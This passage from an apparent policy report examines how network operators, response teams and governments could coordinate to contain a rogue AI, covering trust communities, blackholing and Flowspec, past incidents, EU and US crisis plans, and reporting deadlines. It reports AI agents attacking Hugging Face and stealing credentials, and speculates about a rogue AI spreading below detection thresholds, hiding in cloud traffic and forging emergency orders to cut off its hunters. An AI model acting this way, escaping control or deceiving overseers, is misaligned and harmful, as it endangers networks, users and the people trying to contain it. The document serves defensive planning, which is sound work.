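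In the published accounts, no government or response team helped to connect the two incidents. The lack of help mattered little this time because both companies were willing to talk and the company responsible admitted it within a day. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis, and the four days when nobody knew whose agents were responsible would then have been much more dangerous.

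A response team that held both companies' lists of stolen credentials could have made the match itself. Hugging Face might have sent the team its list to meet a legal reporting deadline, but OpenAI could not have reported credentials that it did not yet know its agents had stolen.

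## How network operators coordinate emergency routing action

Once investigators know some of the addresses where a rogue AI is running, they need carriers to stop the traffic. Network engineers already ask one another for this kind of help, mostly during denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with more traffic than its connection can carry. An engineer at the network under attack writes to or calls a counterpart at another network, describes the traffic and lists the addresses it comes from. The counterpart looks for the same traffic, decides whether to believe the request and, if so, changes the settings on their own network's routers. The requester cannot change those settings, so the process has to succeed separately at every network whose help is needed.

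An engineer without a personal contact at another company has to call its public support line. Engineers who have tried both prefer the contact. Wayne Gustavus of the American carrier Verizon found a private hotline much faster and less frustrating (Gustavus (2006), in *Anyone heard of INOC-DBA?*). On a New Zealand operators' list, an engineer signing as Joe (2003) recommended a closed mailing list full of "ops people who never sleep" and who had the passwords to change their networks' routers.

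### The channels, and which still work

The NSP-SEC list is probably the best known of the trust communities, which are closed, vetted groups whose members act on one another's requests without a contract or legal order. Its founding announcement, in the archives of NANOG (2002), limited membership to people actively dealing with attacks on service providers.

Under the rules on its own page, NSP-SEC asked applicants whether they had authority to act against an attack, and whether that meant logging into a router or calling someone who would. At least two members had to vouch for each newcomer, one of them from a different organisation. The moderators then sent the applicant's details to the whole list, and members had 48 hours to object. The moderators periodically re-vetted existing members because people change jobs. Members promised to help without charge, not to profit from what they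 learned, and not to forward messages without the sender's permission, even to colleagues.

With the 48-hour wait, an outsider could hardly join during an emergency. The rules also excluded engineers who did not work on core transit or content networks. Most of an AI developer's safety staff would probably have been ineligible and would have needed a member to speak for them.

Many security groups use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how widely recipients may share a message. FIRST, the international association of response teams, maintains the labels. In the current version, TLP:RED restricts a message to the individuals who receive it. TLP:AMBER lets them share it with those who need to know in their own organisation and among its clients, while TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients. TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the wider security community, and TLP:CLEAR sets no limit. The labels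 depend on the recipients' good faith. An engineer who receives the evidence for an emergency order under TLP:RED cannot show it to the manager or lawyer who has to approve the filter, so the sender would have to choose a looser label or write a second version.

NSP-SEC no longer exists. Barry Greene, one of its organisers, announced its retirement on 10 January 2025 in a notice that Fraizer (2025) quotes. Many members were retiring, some had died, and the rest were too busy to run it. In *New c-nsp, j-nsp, a-nsp, etc mailing lists*, Greene (2025) wrote that most former members now exchange sensitive information in other closed communities, which he did not name. He pointed newcomers to FIRST's network security group or the security sessions at NANOG meetings.

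The FIRST group started in 2022. When FIRST described it to European research networks, it had about 50 people, a chat channel and two video calls a month. That is enough to build contacts, but it is not a staffed emergency service. John Kristoff, one of the group's chairs, proposed such a group in FIRST's *DDoS routing security BoF* (2022), where he worried that the community "may have splintered too much". He also noted that response teams often have little access to routing tools, which belong to the network engineers.

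INOC-DBA was a private telephone hotline launched in 2002. An engineer could dial another network's autonomous system number to ring a group of phones inside that network, according to Upadhaya's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone System*. Packet Clearing House's *INOC-DBA Hotline Phone Q&A* lists exchanges, equipment makers and response teams among those connected. Packet Clearing House, a nonprofit, told the NANOG list in 2015 that it had rebuilt the system three times with only intermittent grants. Brazil's national response team took over its administration that year, according to WordDisk's *INOC-DBA*.

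The hotline's reliability is doubtful. Bakker (2015), in *Do you have INOC-DBA set up?*, reported receiving three calls on it. Two were silent, presumably because of firewalls, and the third was a test. In August 2026 CERT.br, the Brazilian team, still published its own hotline number, although it does not take incident reports by telephone. Its directory of Brazilian teams also lists a 24-hour hotline number for the carrier Telefônica. Test calls would be needed to confirm that anyone answers these numbers.

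The open forums are more active. As of 2026, NANOG in North America and RIPE in Europe and the Middle East still run public mailing lists and regular meetings. Anyone can use the lists to warn thousands of engineers within minutes, but a rogue AI could read the warning too. The meetings may matter more than the lists in an emergency, because engineers get to know the people there whose warnings they will later have to trust.

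### Why engineers take each other's word

An engineer who gets a request to block an address risks cutting off innocent users. Suppose that the engineer thinks the request is justified with probability p, that the filter would prevent harm B if it is, and that it would do harm H if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)H, or

p > H/(H + B).

If the address belongs to one infected home computer and H is a tenth of B, the engineer needs to be only about 9 per cent sure. If it belongs to a block of cloud servers that thousands of businesses use, and H is nine times B, the engineer needs to be more than 90 per cent sure. The technical evidence might be the same in both cases. When the request comes from a trusted sender, p is higher without further evidence, which saves time.

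*Risky Business* (2017), by Ashwin Mathew and Coye Cheshire, describes how people who secure internet infrastructure rely on personal trust and community membership where contracts and technical checks give them too little assurance. Jesse Sowell's dissertation, *Finding Order in a Contentious Internet* (2015), traces the authority of operator groups to practical knowledge that other operators can judge for themselves. A government official with full legal powers may therefore have less influence on an operator mailing list than a carrier engineer who has been right before.

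Estonia benefited from this kind of trust in 2007. On 27 April, after the government moved a Soviet war memorial in Tallinn, floods of traffic began hitting the websites of ministries, newspapers and banks. Estonia's national response team, led by Hillar Aarelaid, was about a year old. Finland's team and others were helping, but many of the operators who could stop the traffic abroad did not know the Estonian team. By coincidence, RIPE was meeting in Tallinn from 7 to 11 May. The visitors included Kurtis Lindqvist of Netnod, which runs internet exchanges in Sweden, and Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, both of whom the closed groups already trusted.

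Aarelaid's Estonian team had been under attack for ten days when the RIPE meeting opened. Visitors to the meeting vouched for the team. When a heavy new wave began at about 11 pm on 8 May, the Estonians could identify attacking addresses and the visitors could get contacts abroad to block them. This brought relief, but the attacks went on until about 18 May. If RIPE had met in another city that spring, the introductions would probably have taken longer.

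In *At the Boundaries of Peer Production* (2012), Andreas Schmidt compared this response with the later coalition against the Conficker worm. He found that volunteers in many organisations divided the work somewhat like open-source programmers, but restricted membership and access to information. Secrecy is useful because an attacker who could read the list would know which addresses to abandon.

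### What one network can ask another to block

An engineer can quickly block an address across hundreds of routers with one announcement. The usual method is remotely triggered blackholing, which Kumari and McPherson (2009) describe step by step in *Remote Triggered Black Hole Filtering with Unicast Reverse Path Forwarding (uRPF)*. The operator first sets up every router at the edge of the network to drop any traffic routed to a chosen "discard address". During an attack, an engineer uses one trigger router to announce the target's address to the others with an agreed tag. The tag makes those routers point the target's address at the discard address, so they drop the traffic as it enters the network.

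This basic version drops traffic by destination. If an attacker floods a bank's server, blackholing it protects the bank's neighbours but takes the server offline, as the attacker intended. Used against a rogue AI's server, it would stop replies and instructions from reaching the AI through that network. Most of the AI's connections through the network would fail because they need traffic in both directions. The AI could still send packets out, however, and some attacks need only one packet.

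Blackholing by source stops those packets as well. A router checks whether it has a valid route back to each packet's sender, and drops the packet if that route leads to the discard address. Kumari and McPherson advise operators to refuse source-blackholing requests from other networks and to apply only those that come from systems they control.

The tools for asking other networks are more restricted.

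| Tool | What it can express | Which addresses the requester can cover | How far it travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackholing inside one network | Drop everything to an address or, with the extra check, from it | Any | The operator's own routers |
| BLACKHOLE community | Drop everything to an address | Those the requester is authorised to announce | The receiving network, which should not pass it on |
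| Flowspec | Drop, slow, redirect or mark traffic by address, protocol, port, packet length and other features | By default, destinations that the requester announces | As far as successive networks accept it |
| UTRS, a shared feed | Drop everything to an address; newer versions also carry Flowspec rules | Members' own | All members, each of which decides whether to apply it |

The BLACKHOLE community is a standard tag, written 65535:666, that a network attaches to a BGP announcement to ask its neighbour to discard traffic. According to *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016), the tag is advisory and the two networks must agree on its use beforehand. The receiving network must also check that the requester has the right to announce the address. Internet exchanges can apply the same limits to their members. BKNIX, an exchange in Thailand, accepts only single addresses from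 the member's own range, according to its *Blackholing* instructions.

Flowspec is more precise. It can express a rule such as "discard packets from this address to our web server on port 80", so the server can stay online for everyone else. *Dissemination of Flow Specification Rules*, by Loibl, Hares and colleagues, sets a default check that requires the rule to name a destination and to come from the neighbour that provides the best route to that destination, on the reasoning that a network harms nobody else by refusing traffic addressed to itself. Operators can relax the check by hand. The IETF's *Revised Validation Procedure for BGP Flow Specifications* later made Flowspec easier to manage inside a single network, but it rules out using that change to coordinate filtering between networks.

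These checks help protect the tools against forged requests, but they also make them poorly suited to containment. A hospital's network can ask its carrier to block a rogue AI's traffic to the hospital, but it can't use a BLACKHOLE tag to make carriers cut off the AI's server, because that address belongs to someone else. The network that hosts the server could send the tag, but if it is willing to help, it can simply disconnect the machine. If the host doesn't answer, responders have to use closed mailing lists and the telephone to persuade each carrier to install its own filter.

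### A shared feed with few users

The Unwanted Traffic Removal Service (UTRS), run by the security company Team Cymru, spreads blackhole requests more widely. A member announces one of its own addresses to a central server, which passes the request to all other members. Team Cymru's *DDoS Mitigation* says that UTRS has more than 1,300 member networks, including some Tier 1 carriers, and that updates arrive within seconds.

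Independent measurements are less encouraging. For *Peering into the Darkness* (2024), Anghel, Vetrivel and colleagues joined the service with their own network and recorded its announcements for six months, from October 2022 to April 2023. Only 124 members sent any. The announcements covered an average of 357 targets a day, and about a fifth lasted less than five minutes. The researchers also ran decoy servers to record one common type of attack. About 1 per cent of the recorded attacks on members coincided with a blackhole request, or about 9 per cent if the researchers allowed 12 hours on either side. APNIC's *The use of UTRS in combating DDoS attacks* (2023) explains that joining is less worthwhile when few other networks have joined, and that only about 1 per cent of the world's networks had done so.

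Members do not always act on the requests they receive. *Who's Got My Back?* tested which networks blocked the traffic and detected 562 doing so at any one time, well under half the membership Team Cymru reports. Which networks act matters more than how many, since in the Code-Red simulation the 40 best-connected networks did more to contain the worm than thousands at the edge.

UTRS could in principle carry a list of rogue AI addresses if Team Cymru changed its rules, but operators would probably object. When the service was discussed on the NANOG list in 2014, the engineer Job Snijders called it "quite a leap" to let one organisation inject blackholes for any address. Herrin (2014) replied in *Unwanted Traffic Removal Service (UTRS)* that BGP already lets a single provider do similar damage, and gave the YouTube outage of 2008 as an example.

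A more aggressive option is for carriers to announce a rogue AI's addresses themselves and discard the traffic that arrives. *ARTEMIS* (2018), a study of how to recover from route hijacks, found that a similar technique, having a few large organisations announce the correct route, worked much better than asking even ten networks to filter the false one. The carriers' announcements would draw in traffic from networks that had never agreed to help, but this would amount to hijacking the addresses on purpose, and a mistake could spread around the world.

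### Slammer, January 2003

The Slammer worm began to spread at about 12:30 am New York time on Saturday 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft database software with a single packet and reached about 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, which was too fast for any network of human contacts to prevent.

A participant recalls in APNIC's *Slammer* (2023) that engineers in private security groups identified the Slammer worm's traffic almost at once and recommended blocking port 1434, the channel it used. In a message from the time, someone signing as JEff reported that most major providers were filtering the port and that the worm's scans had fallen. Even so, networks were unstable for many hours while filters spread and owners took infected machines offline. Company IT teams mostly had the problem under control by late Saturday, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *SQL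 Slammer Hits Web Hard* (2003), though some were still patching on Monday.

Responders were lucky that Slammer always used the same port, and one that few people needed to reach across the open internet. Operators could block that port without a list of infected addresses and without much harm to customers, so engineers needed little persuading.

### Pakistan and YouTube, February 2008

In February 2008, Pakistan's government ordered a block on YouTube. To carry it out, Pakistan Telecom set up a dead-end route for 256 of YouTube's addresses. On 24 February it accidentally announced the route to its carrier in Hong Kong, PCCW, which passed it on. YouTube was announcing a block of 1,024 addresses that included these 256. Routers use the more specific route, so they sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan.

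*The Day the YouTube Died* (Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski, 2008) reconstructs the events almost to the second. The false route appeared at 18:47:45 UTC and within 105 seconds had reached all 97 networks that would carry it. YouTube responded at 20:07 by announcing the same 256 addresses, and about 11 minutes later it announced two smaller blocks to draw the traffic back. PCCW cut off the false route at 20:59:39, about two hours and 12 minutes after it appeared.

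YouTube's countermeasures only partly worked. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking* shows that 105 of its monitoring points had a route to the block of 256 addresses, but only 21 had one to the smaller block it checked. In *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, Ulevitch (2008) suspected that filters at YouTube's own carriers had rejected its first correction, which suggests that safeguards against bad routes can also delay the fix.

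Engineers on the open NANOG list were meanwhile working out the cause, and ferg, in *YouTube IP Hijacking*, linked the hijack to news of Pakistan's ban. The timelines do not record when anyone first reached PCCW, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from reaching the carrier and how much from the carrier acting. YouTube itself took about 80 minutes to react. This was an easy case because the victim was famous, everyone could see the false route, and one carrier could end the problem alone. Brown and colleagues warned that most networks had too few contacts among routing and security engineers to get help quickly.

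### Missing countries and missing accountability

Contacts are spread unevenly, though not simply according to wealth. Of the 43 networks for which Anghel and colleagues matched UTRS requests to recorded attacks, 11 were in Brazil, 9 in the United States and 7 in Argentina. But the five chairs FIRST listed for its network security group came from Austria, Portugal, Japan and the United States, and one also had ties to Estonia. Engineers who cannot afford to travel to meetings, or who work in another language, have fewer chances to find two people to vouch for them.

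Politics can cut off other contacts. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian member teams in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. In China, a few state-owned carriers handle most international traffic, so an engineer there may need official permission before acting on a foreigner's request. Because national laws might keep some members from posting, NSP-SEC's rules allowed them to reply privately. Private replies are useful, but the other members don't see them and so can't tell which networks have acted.

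The system also depends on a small number of volunteers. NSP-SEC closed after more than 22 years because it lacked people to administer it. Its successors may be more effective, as Greene believes, but a government has to find out who they are before it can call on them in an emergency.

Outsiders have little means of holding these groups to account. Only NSP-SEC's administrators could see the full list of members, and only members could read the archive. A member facing objections had 72 hours to answer them, but the rules gave no such right to the owner of a blocked address. In *NSP-SEC* (Evron, 2010), a critic complains that newcomers find it nearly impossible to meet trusted people, and Gadi Evron answers that gaining trust is a process. A slow process may suit a young engineer, but a company that had lost its connection because of a mistaken filter would want a faster answer.

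A rogue AI could make such mistakes more likely by sending its traffic from ordinary cloud addresses, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. To a carrier, encrypted traffic from those addresses looks much like a business using an online service. Flowspec could match the AI's traffic by address, port and packet length, but legitimate customers' traffic may share all three. The carrier would then have to block those customers along with the AI, or ask the cloud provider to find the account responsible.

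## National response teams and government cyber crisis plans

A government that does not know the engineers' private groups can turn to official channels, which link national response teams, crisis managers and diplomats. Governments can use these channels to share information, such as which addresses a rogue AI is using, and to coordinate voluntary action, such as having carriers in five countries filter those addresses at the same hour. They can give binding orders to companies at home, within the limits of their laws, but almost none of the channels between governments allow such orders.

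### Response teams and their networks

A national response team spends much of its time passing on warnings. If a bank in Thailand finds that a server in Poland is attacking it, the bank can tell the Thai team, which writes to the Polish team, which calls the company that hosts the server. Each handover takes time, but the hosting company hears from a team it probably knows instead of a foreign bank. The company may still refuse to act, unless Polish law lets an authority order it to.

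The first such team formed at Carnegie Mellon University in the weeks after the Morris worm of November 1988. Another worm spread a year later, and the teams that fought it had trouble working across time zones and languages. In 1990 they founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries. Many member teams belong to companies, so a national team can use FIRST's directory to find its counterpart at a cloud provider as well as in a foreign government. New teams need two existing members to sponsor them. FIRST is an association and cannot give its members orders.

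Regional networks do similar work among neighbouring countries. APCERT covers the Asia-Pacific and holds a drill every year, and Africa, the Americas, Europe and the Islamic world have comparable groups. These networks make it more likely that when one team calls another, the person who answers has dealt with the caller before.

Response teams and their governments vary widely in what they can order at home. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies, but not to private companies. In December 2020 it told those agencies to disconnect compromised SolarWinds software immediately and report by noon the next day, which is about as fast as government orders get. The European Union's NIS2 directive goes further by requiring member states to let their authorities issue binding instructions to operators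 of essential services, including large cloud companies. However, authority over a cloud company belongs mainly to the country where it has its main EU establishment. If that is Ireland, a German authority has to ask the Irish one for help.

### How an incident rises through the European Union

The EU has a detailed, non-binding plan for cyber crises that cross borders. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025), usually called the Cyber Blueprint, replaced a 2017 plan and keeps its three levels: technical, operational and political.

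Suppose that a hospital in Lyon and a university in Vienna each find an unknown AI running on their servers. The case would rise roughly like this:

1. The hospital and the university report to the French and Austrian authorities. The national response teams help with the break-ins, and the Blueprint encourages them to share what they find with other countries. Under NIS2 they must inform the other affected states when they know that a significant incident concerns more than one.
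2. The teams compare their evidence through the CSIRTs Network, which links the national teams with the team that protects the EU's own institutions. If the evidence matches, the network can advise that this may be a "large-scale cybersecurity incident", meaning one that exceeds a state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two states.
3. The advice goes to EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises. Its officials work out what the incident means for hospitals, banks and other services, propose measures and brief the Council, where the member states' governments meet.
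4. The Council can ask for more briefings and decide on a political response, including a diplomatic one. The country that holds its rotating presidency can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR), the EU's general procedure for crises of any kind, after consulting the affected states and the EU's executive. In its full mode, the presidency calls round tables of the main participants.
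5. Member states use their own legal powers to make companies act.

The shared picture of an incident is therefore assembled at EU level, while any orders come from national governments. States can act at home without waiting for the EU level. Each network also decides when to activate, so the technical teams can start work while the crisis managers are still deciding.

The CSIRTs Network originated in a 2016 directive, according to *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint* (2025), from Belgium's cyber agency, the CCB. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the daily operations of both that network and EU-CyCLONe, as its *New Cyber Blueprint to Scale Up the EU Cybersecurity Crisis Management* describes. The people involved therefore deal with one another regularly, and EU-CyCLONe keeps an up-to-date list of crisis officials and their contact details.

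The Blueprint sets almost no deadlines for the response itself. The exception is that the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security firms that states can call on, should start work within 24 hours of a request. For everything else, the Blueprint uses phrases such as "without delay".

The Blueprint's definitions could also make it harder to respond to a rogue AI. An "incident" has to compromise data or services. A copy of the AI on the hospital's hacked server clearly does, but a copy on a rented cloud server may not, because the server is doing what a paying customer asked. A careful AI might also disrupt so little as it spreads that it stays below the threshold for a large-scale incident. The Blueprint does cover "potential" large-scale incidents, so officials could raise the alarm early, but they would have to argue from what the AI might do next.

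Some of the Blueprint's supporting work is not due until 2027. EU-CyCLONe has until June of that year to agree on a common scale of severity, without which countries may rate the same incident differently. The Council also wants the networks to agree on a set of secure communication tools by the end of 2027, and to prepare for crises in which the internet or telephone networks fail. Containing an AI could itself cause such a failure if carriers had to filter traffic heavily.

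The EU has one way to give companies orders across borders, through sanctions, although it lies outside the Blueprint's routine steps. On 1 March 2022 the Council adopted a sanctions regulation that banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, and internet providers in all the member states had to comply from the next day. This was three days after the president of the European Commission announced the ban, which is fast for a binding order that covers 27 countries, but the member states had to agree unanimously. The order also named particular companies, and it would be harder to write one against software with no owner and a changing list of addresses.

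### The American plan and its unfinished update

The US National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016, divides the work into four lines of effort, listed in SiliconANGLE's *CISA releases draft updates to National Cyber Incident Response for public comment* (2024). In "asset response", CISA helps victims protect their systems and looks for others at risk. In "threat response", the FBI and the Justice Department investigate the attacker. The intelligence agencies provide "intelligence support", and the victim runs its own "affected entity response", which includes keeping its services going and talking to its customers.

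A presidential directive from the same year sets out how the government escalates its response to a cyber incident. Agencies grade the incident from 0 to 5, and level 3 or above counts as significant. For a significant incident, the lead agencies form a Unified Coordination Group, which can include companies and foreign governments. A White House group above it coordinates policy and prepares decisions for the president's senior advisers. The Unified Coordination Group does not change any agency's legal powers. It can agree that the FBI will call one company and CISA another, but it gains no new authority over those companies.

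In December 2024, CISA published a 42-page draft update to the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, the first proposed change since 2016, according to The Record's *CISA releases first draft of updated National Cyber Incident Response Plan*. CISA's *New and Noteworthy An Update on the National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024) lists 60 organisations on the planning team, some of them international, and expects another round of changes before the plan goes for federal approval. CISA noted on the title page of its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update Public Comment Draft* (2024) that the text did not represent the government's final position. CISA (2024) extended the deadline for comments from 15 January to 14 February 2025. No final version appears to have followed, so the government still seems to rely on the 2016 plan, which predates widespread concern about AI agents.

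CISA shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 at the end of that year. A smaller agency can still send a warning to London as quickly as before, but it has fewer people to call hundreds of companies and answer their questions.

In January 2025, CISA also issued an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, developed after two exercises with AI companies and other partners. The voluntary playbook covers information sharing and some joint defence. It explains what a company should report when it finds an attack on an AI system or a flaw in one, and what CISA does with the report, including when CISA may share it with other agencies and foreign partners. A company like Hugging Face could use it as a checklist for reporting stolen credentials and the internet addresses used in an attack. The playbook does not specify when to cut off a rogue AI or give anyone the authority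 to decide this.

### Contacts between governments that are not allies

Response teams in rival countries may have no working relationship, and their governments may suspect each other of the attack. Diplomats have set up contact lists partly for this situation. One of these, the UN's Points of Contact Directory, opened in May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined. A state can name a technical contact, often in its response team, and a diplomatic contact who can speak for the government. The UN sends test messages to check that the contacts still answer.

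The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has an older list of contacts for cyber incidents. Its 57 member states, including the United States and Russia, agreed in 2013 to name these contacts as one of several confidence-building measures, and the organisation runs its own communication checks. Both lists help a government quickly find out whom to ask, but the government it contacts has no obligation to give a useful answer. A direct incident channel between the United States and China would have the same limit. The police's 24-hour contact networks mainly help investigators preserve evidence.

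| Channel | Sharing information | Coordinating voluntary action | Commanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST and regional networks | Yes | Yes, among member teams | No |
| CSIRTs Network | Yes | Yes, including mutual assistance | No |
| EU-CyCLONe | Yes | Yes, and it proposes measures | No |
| The Council, through the IPCR | Yes | Yes, at political level | Not through the IPCR; the Council can adopt binding sanctions separately |
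| CISA's AI playbook | Yes | Yes, with companies and partner agencies | No |
| UN directory and OSCE contacts | Yes | Only as far as two governments agree | No |

A communication channel without the power to give orders can still be enough if everyone wants the AI stopped. The companies in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face cooperated without any order. Orders matter for the last few holdouts, such as a hosting company that fears lawsuits or ignores foreign callers, and only that company's own government can issue them.

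### Reporting deadlines

Official channels can pass on only what someone has reported. Several recent laws set reporting deadlines. The last column of the table shows how many copies each original copy would have become by each deadline if the number doubled every two days, as in the earlier example.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first report | In force | Copies by the deadline |
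|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Operators of important services, to the national response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Since 18 October 2024, through national laws, many of them late | 1.4, then 2.8 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Since 2 August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later | No fixed limit |
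| Code of practice under the AI Act | Developers that signed it, to the AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary; since August 2025 | 2; 5.7; 32; 181 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, to national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise | Originally 2 August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone the high-risk rules | 2; 32; 181 |
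| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 | 181; 1.4 |

These are upper limits, and a frightened company would presumably call much sooner. But they start only when the company knows that something reportable has happened. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI learned of its agents' role on 20 July. A five-day limit counted from then would have run out four weeks after the first alert and four days after OpenAI told the public.

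The 24-hour warning under NIS2 comes closest to a response measured in hours. The reporting organisation must say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected, and the response team should reply within another 24 hours if possible. The hospital in Lyon could therefore wait two days for the first advice, even if it obeyed the law and its response team did its job properly.

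Of these rules, the code of practice addresses runaway models most clearly. Its five-day category includes a model copying itself to a place outside its developer's control. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer might not have to tell California about an AI that spread without hurting anyone or being caught in such a deception.

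The reports also go to different recipients. Under NIS2, they go to response teams that belong to the CSIRTs Network. The AI Office in Brussels and California's emergency office would each have to pass on the reports they receive before a carrier could act on them.

### What exercises have found

Governments have practised for large cyberattacks since 2006, when the United States held its first Cyber Storm exercise with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to the official report, participants handled single attacks fairly well, but mostly treated connected incidents as separate events and struggled to form an overall picture. Twenty years later, OpenAI and Hugging Face had the same difficulty despite having far better tools.

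The first Cyber Europe exercise, in November 2010, tested whether European states could reach one another. Afterwards, 55 per cent of the countries were not confident that they could quickly identify the right contact in a real crisis, even with the directories they had. That figure is surely out of date, since ENISA has run the exercise roughly every two years and the EU has built EU-CyCLONe and its contact list. But the same problem could affect the UN directory, which is new and much larger.

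Neither exercise produced a figure for how many hours it takes to get a foreign carrier or cloud company to cut something off. Exercises are a poor way to measure this because participants know the date and have staff waiting by the telephone. The Blueprint asks EU-CyCLONe and the CSIRTs Network to fix problems that exercises reveal, especially in their cooperation with each other, which suggests that the links between the networks still need work. It also invites ENISA to test the whole Blueprint, including the political level, in the next Cyber Europe exercise.

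### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Allied governments recently handled a real warning from AI companies. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

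The public part began on Wednesday 2 December, when the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US government networks, urged their operators to "immediately accelerate" a planned move to newer encryption. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Eight technology companies endorsed the advice within hours. On Thursday, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. By then, Germany's federal cybersecurity office had issued an appeal similar to the NSA's (Teraz.sk, 2026, *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI*).

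The allies shared information well enough for Britain to back up the American warning within a day, but they did not all respond to it in the same way. The NSA wanted its networks to move faster, while the NCSC kept its existing timetable, which gives the most important systems until the end of 2030. Both positions may be sensible, since each agency was advising different organisations, but a carrier with customers in both countries would have received different advice about how urgently to act.

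How fast the channel worked is not publicly known, because the companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries and neither government has published when Britain was told. The matter was also less urgent than a spreading AI would be, since the companies had made their discoveries "in recent months" and the governments had time to agree on their wording.

Public communication went badly. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed signals that left cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the threat, while Bitcoin plunged. Anthropic had added to the confusion on Monday by publishing a different finding, about the newer encryption that everyone was supposed to be moving to. By Saturday, the companies and the administration were issuing coordinated statements to calm the public.

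Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, blames much of this on secrecy. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted one short statement without technical details, and Soghoian understands that the experts who knew more had promised not to talk. Secrecy about how to break encryption makes sense, since attackers could use the details. But a list of a rogue AI's addresses is of little use until thousands of network engineers have it, and most engineers have no security clearance. A government that received such a list through a classified channel would need permission before passing it on. Sending a second, unclassified version through the response teams from the start would avoid that delay.

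The US government may also have had more control over the two companies than "consultation" implies. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime" and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the US government can command its domestic developers in a way the UK government cannot.

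## Forged emergency orders and how to authenticate real ones

Suppose a carrier receives an email that appears to come from a national response team, listing 4,000 IP addresses to block within the hour. The addresses may belong to machines running a rogue AI, but if an impostor sent the email, they may belong to a group of hospitals, and the carrier will cause an outage by obeying. Someone who can pass for an authorised sender doesn't need to break into any routers, because companies that trust the sender will block the addresses themselves.

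A rogue AI could use forged orders to shut down healthy systems, perhaps starting with those of the people hunting it. It could also send enough forgeries that engineers stop believing real orders, and a few might be enough. In the earlier example of a block of cloud servers used by thousands of businesses, an engineer had to be more than 90 per cent sure before blocking it. If one order in ten is forged and engineers can't tell which, they would be right not to act on any order without checking it.

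### Fake police requests

The best-documented forgeries of this kind are fake emergency data requests. American police normally need a warrant or subpoena to get a customer's details from a technology company, but when someone is in danger, an officer can request them immediately without court papers. The company must then choose between refusing, which may lead to someone's death, and complying, which may give a customer's data to a criminal (Krebs on Security, 2024).

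Criminals steal the password to a police or government mailbox, mostly by phishing, or buy a stolen one, then write to the company from a genuine official address. In 2021 a teenager in Britain was selling this service for $100 to $250 per request, according to Krebs on Security (2022). By 2024 another seller was charging $1,000 to $3,000 and claimed to control government mailboxes in more than 25 countries.

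Meta, Apple, Google and Twitter were among the companies that fell for fake requests for customer data, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in the IAPP's *Report tech companies tricked by fraudulent requests provide customers sensitive data*. Criminals used the data to break into accounts and to extort women and minors. Some forgeries don't require a stolen mailbox. 404 Media reports that Verizon gave a woman's address and phone logs to an alleged stalker who had posed as a police officer using an email address from ProtonMail, a public email service.

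In November 2024, the FBI's *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* warned companies that criminals were probably sending forged requests from hacked American and foreign government mailboxes, and that they exploited urgency to make reviewers skip checks. It advised reviewers to look for doctored signatures and for legal codes that did not fit the country, and to contact both the sender and the originating authority if in doubt. PayPal had refused a forged request with a case number and a legal code. Contacting the authority separately is the most useful part of this advice, because a capable AI would probably get the legal codes right, and writing back to the sender is useless if the forger controls the mailbox.

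Companies get too many of these requests to investigate each one at length. Verizon received more than 36,000 in the second half of 2023, or about 200 a day, and supplied records in response to about 90 per cent of all police demands. Kodex, which screens such requests for about 60 technology firms, told Krebs on Security that 485 of the 1,597 emergency requests it processed in a year failed a second check. Some of the 485 may have been genuine requests with faulty paperwork, but a failure rate of 30 per cent is too high for a company to trust requests by default.

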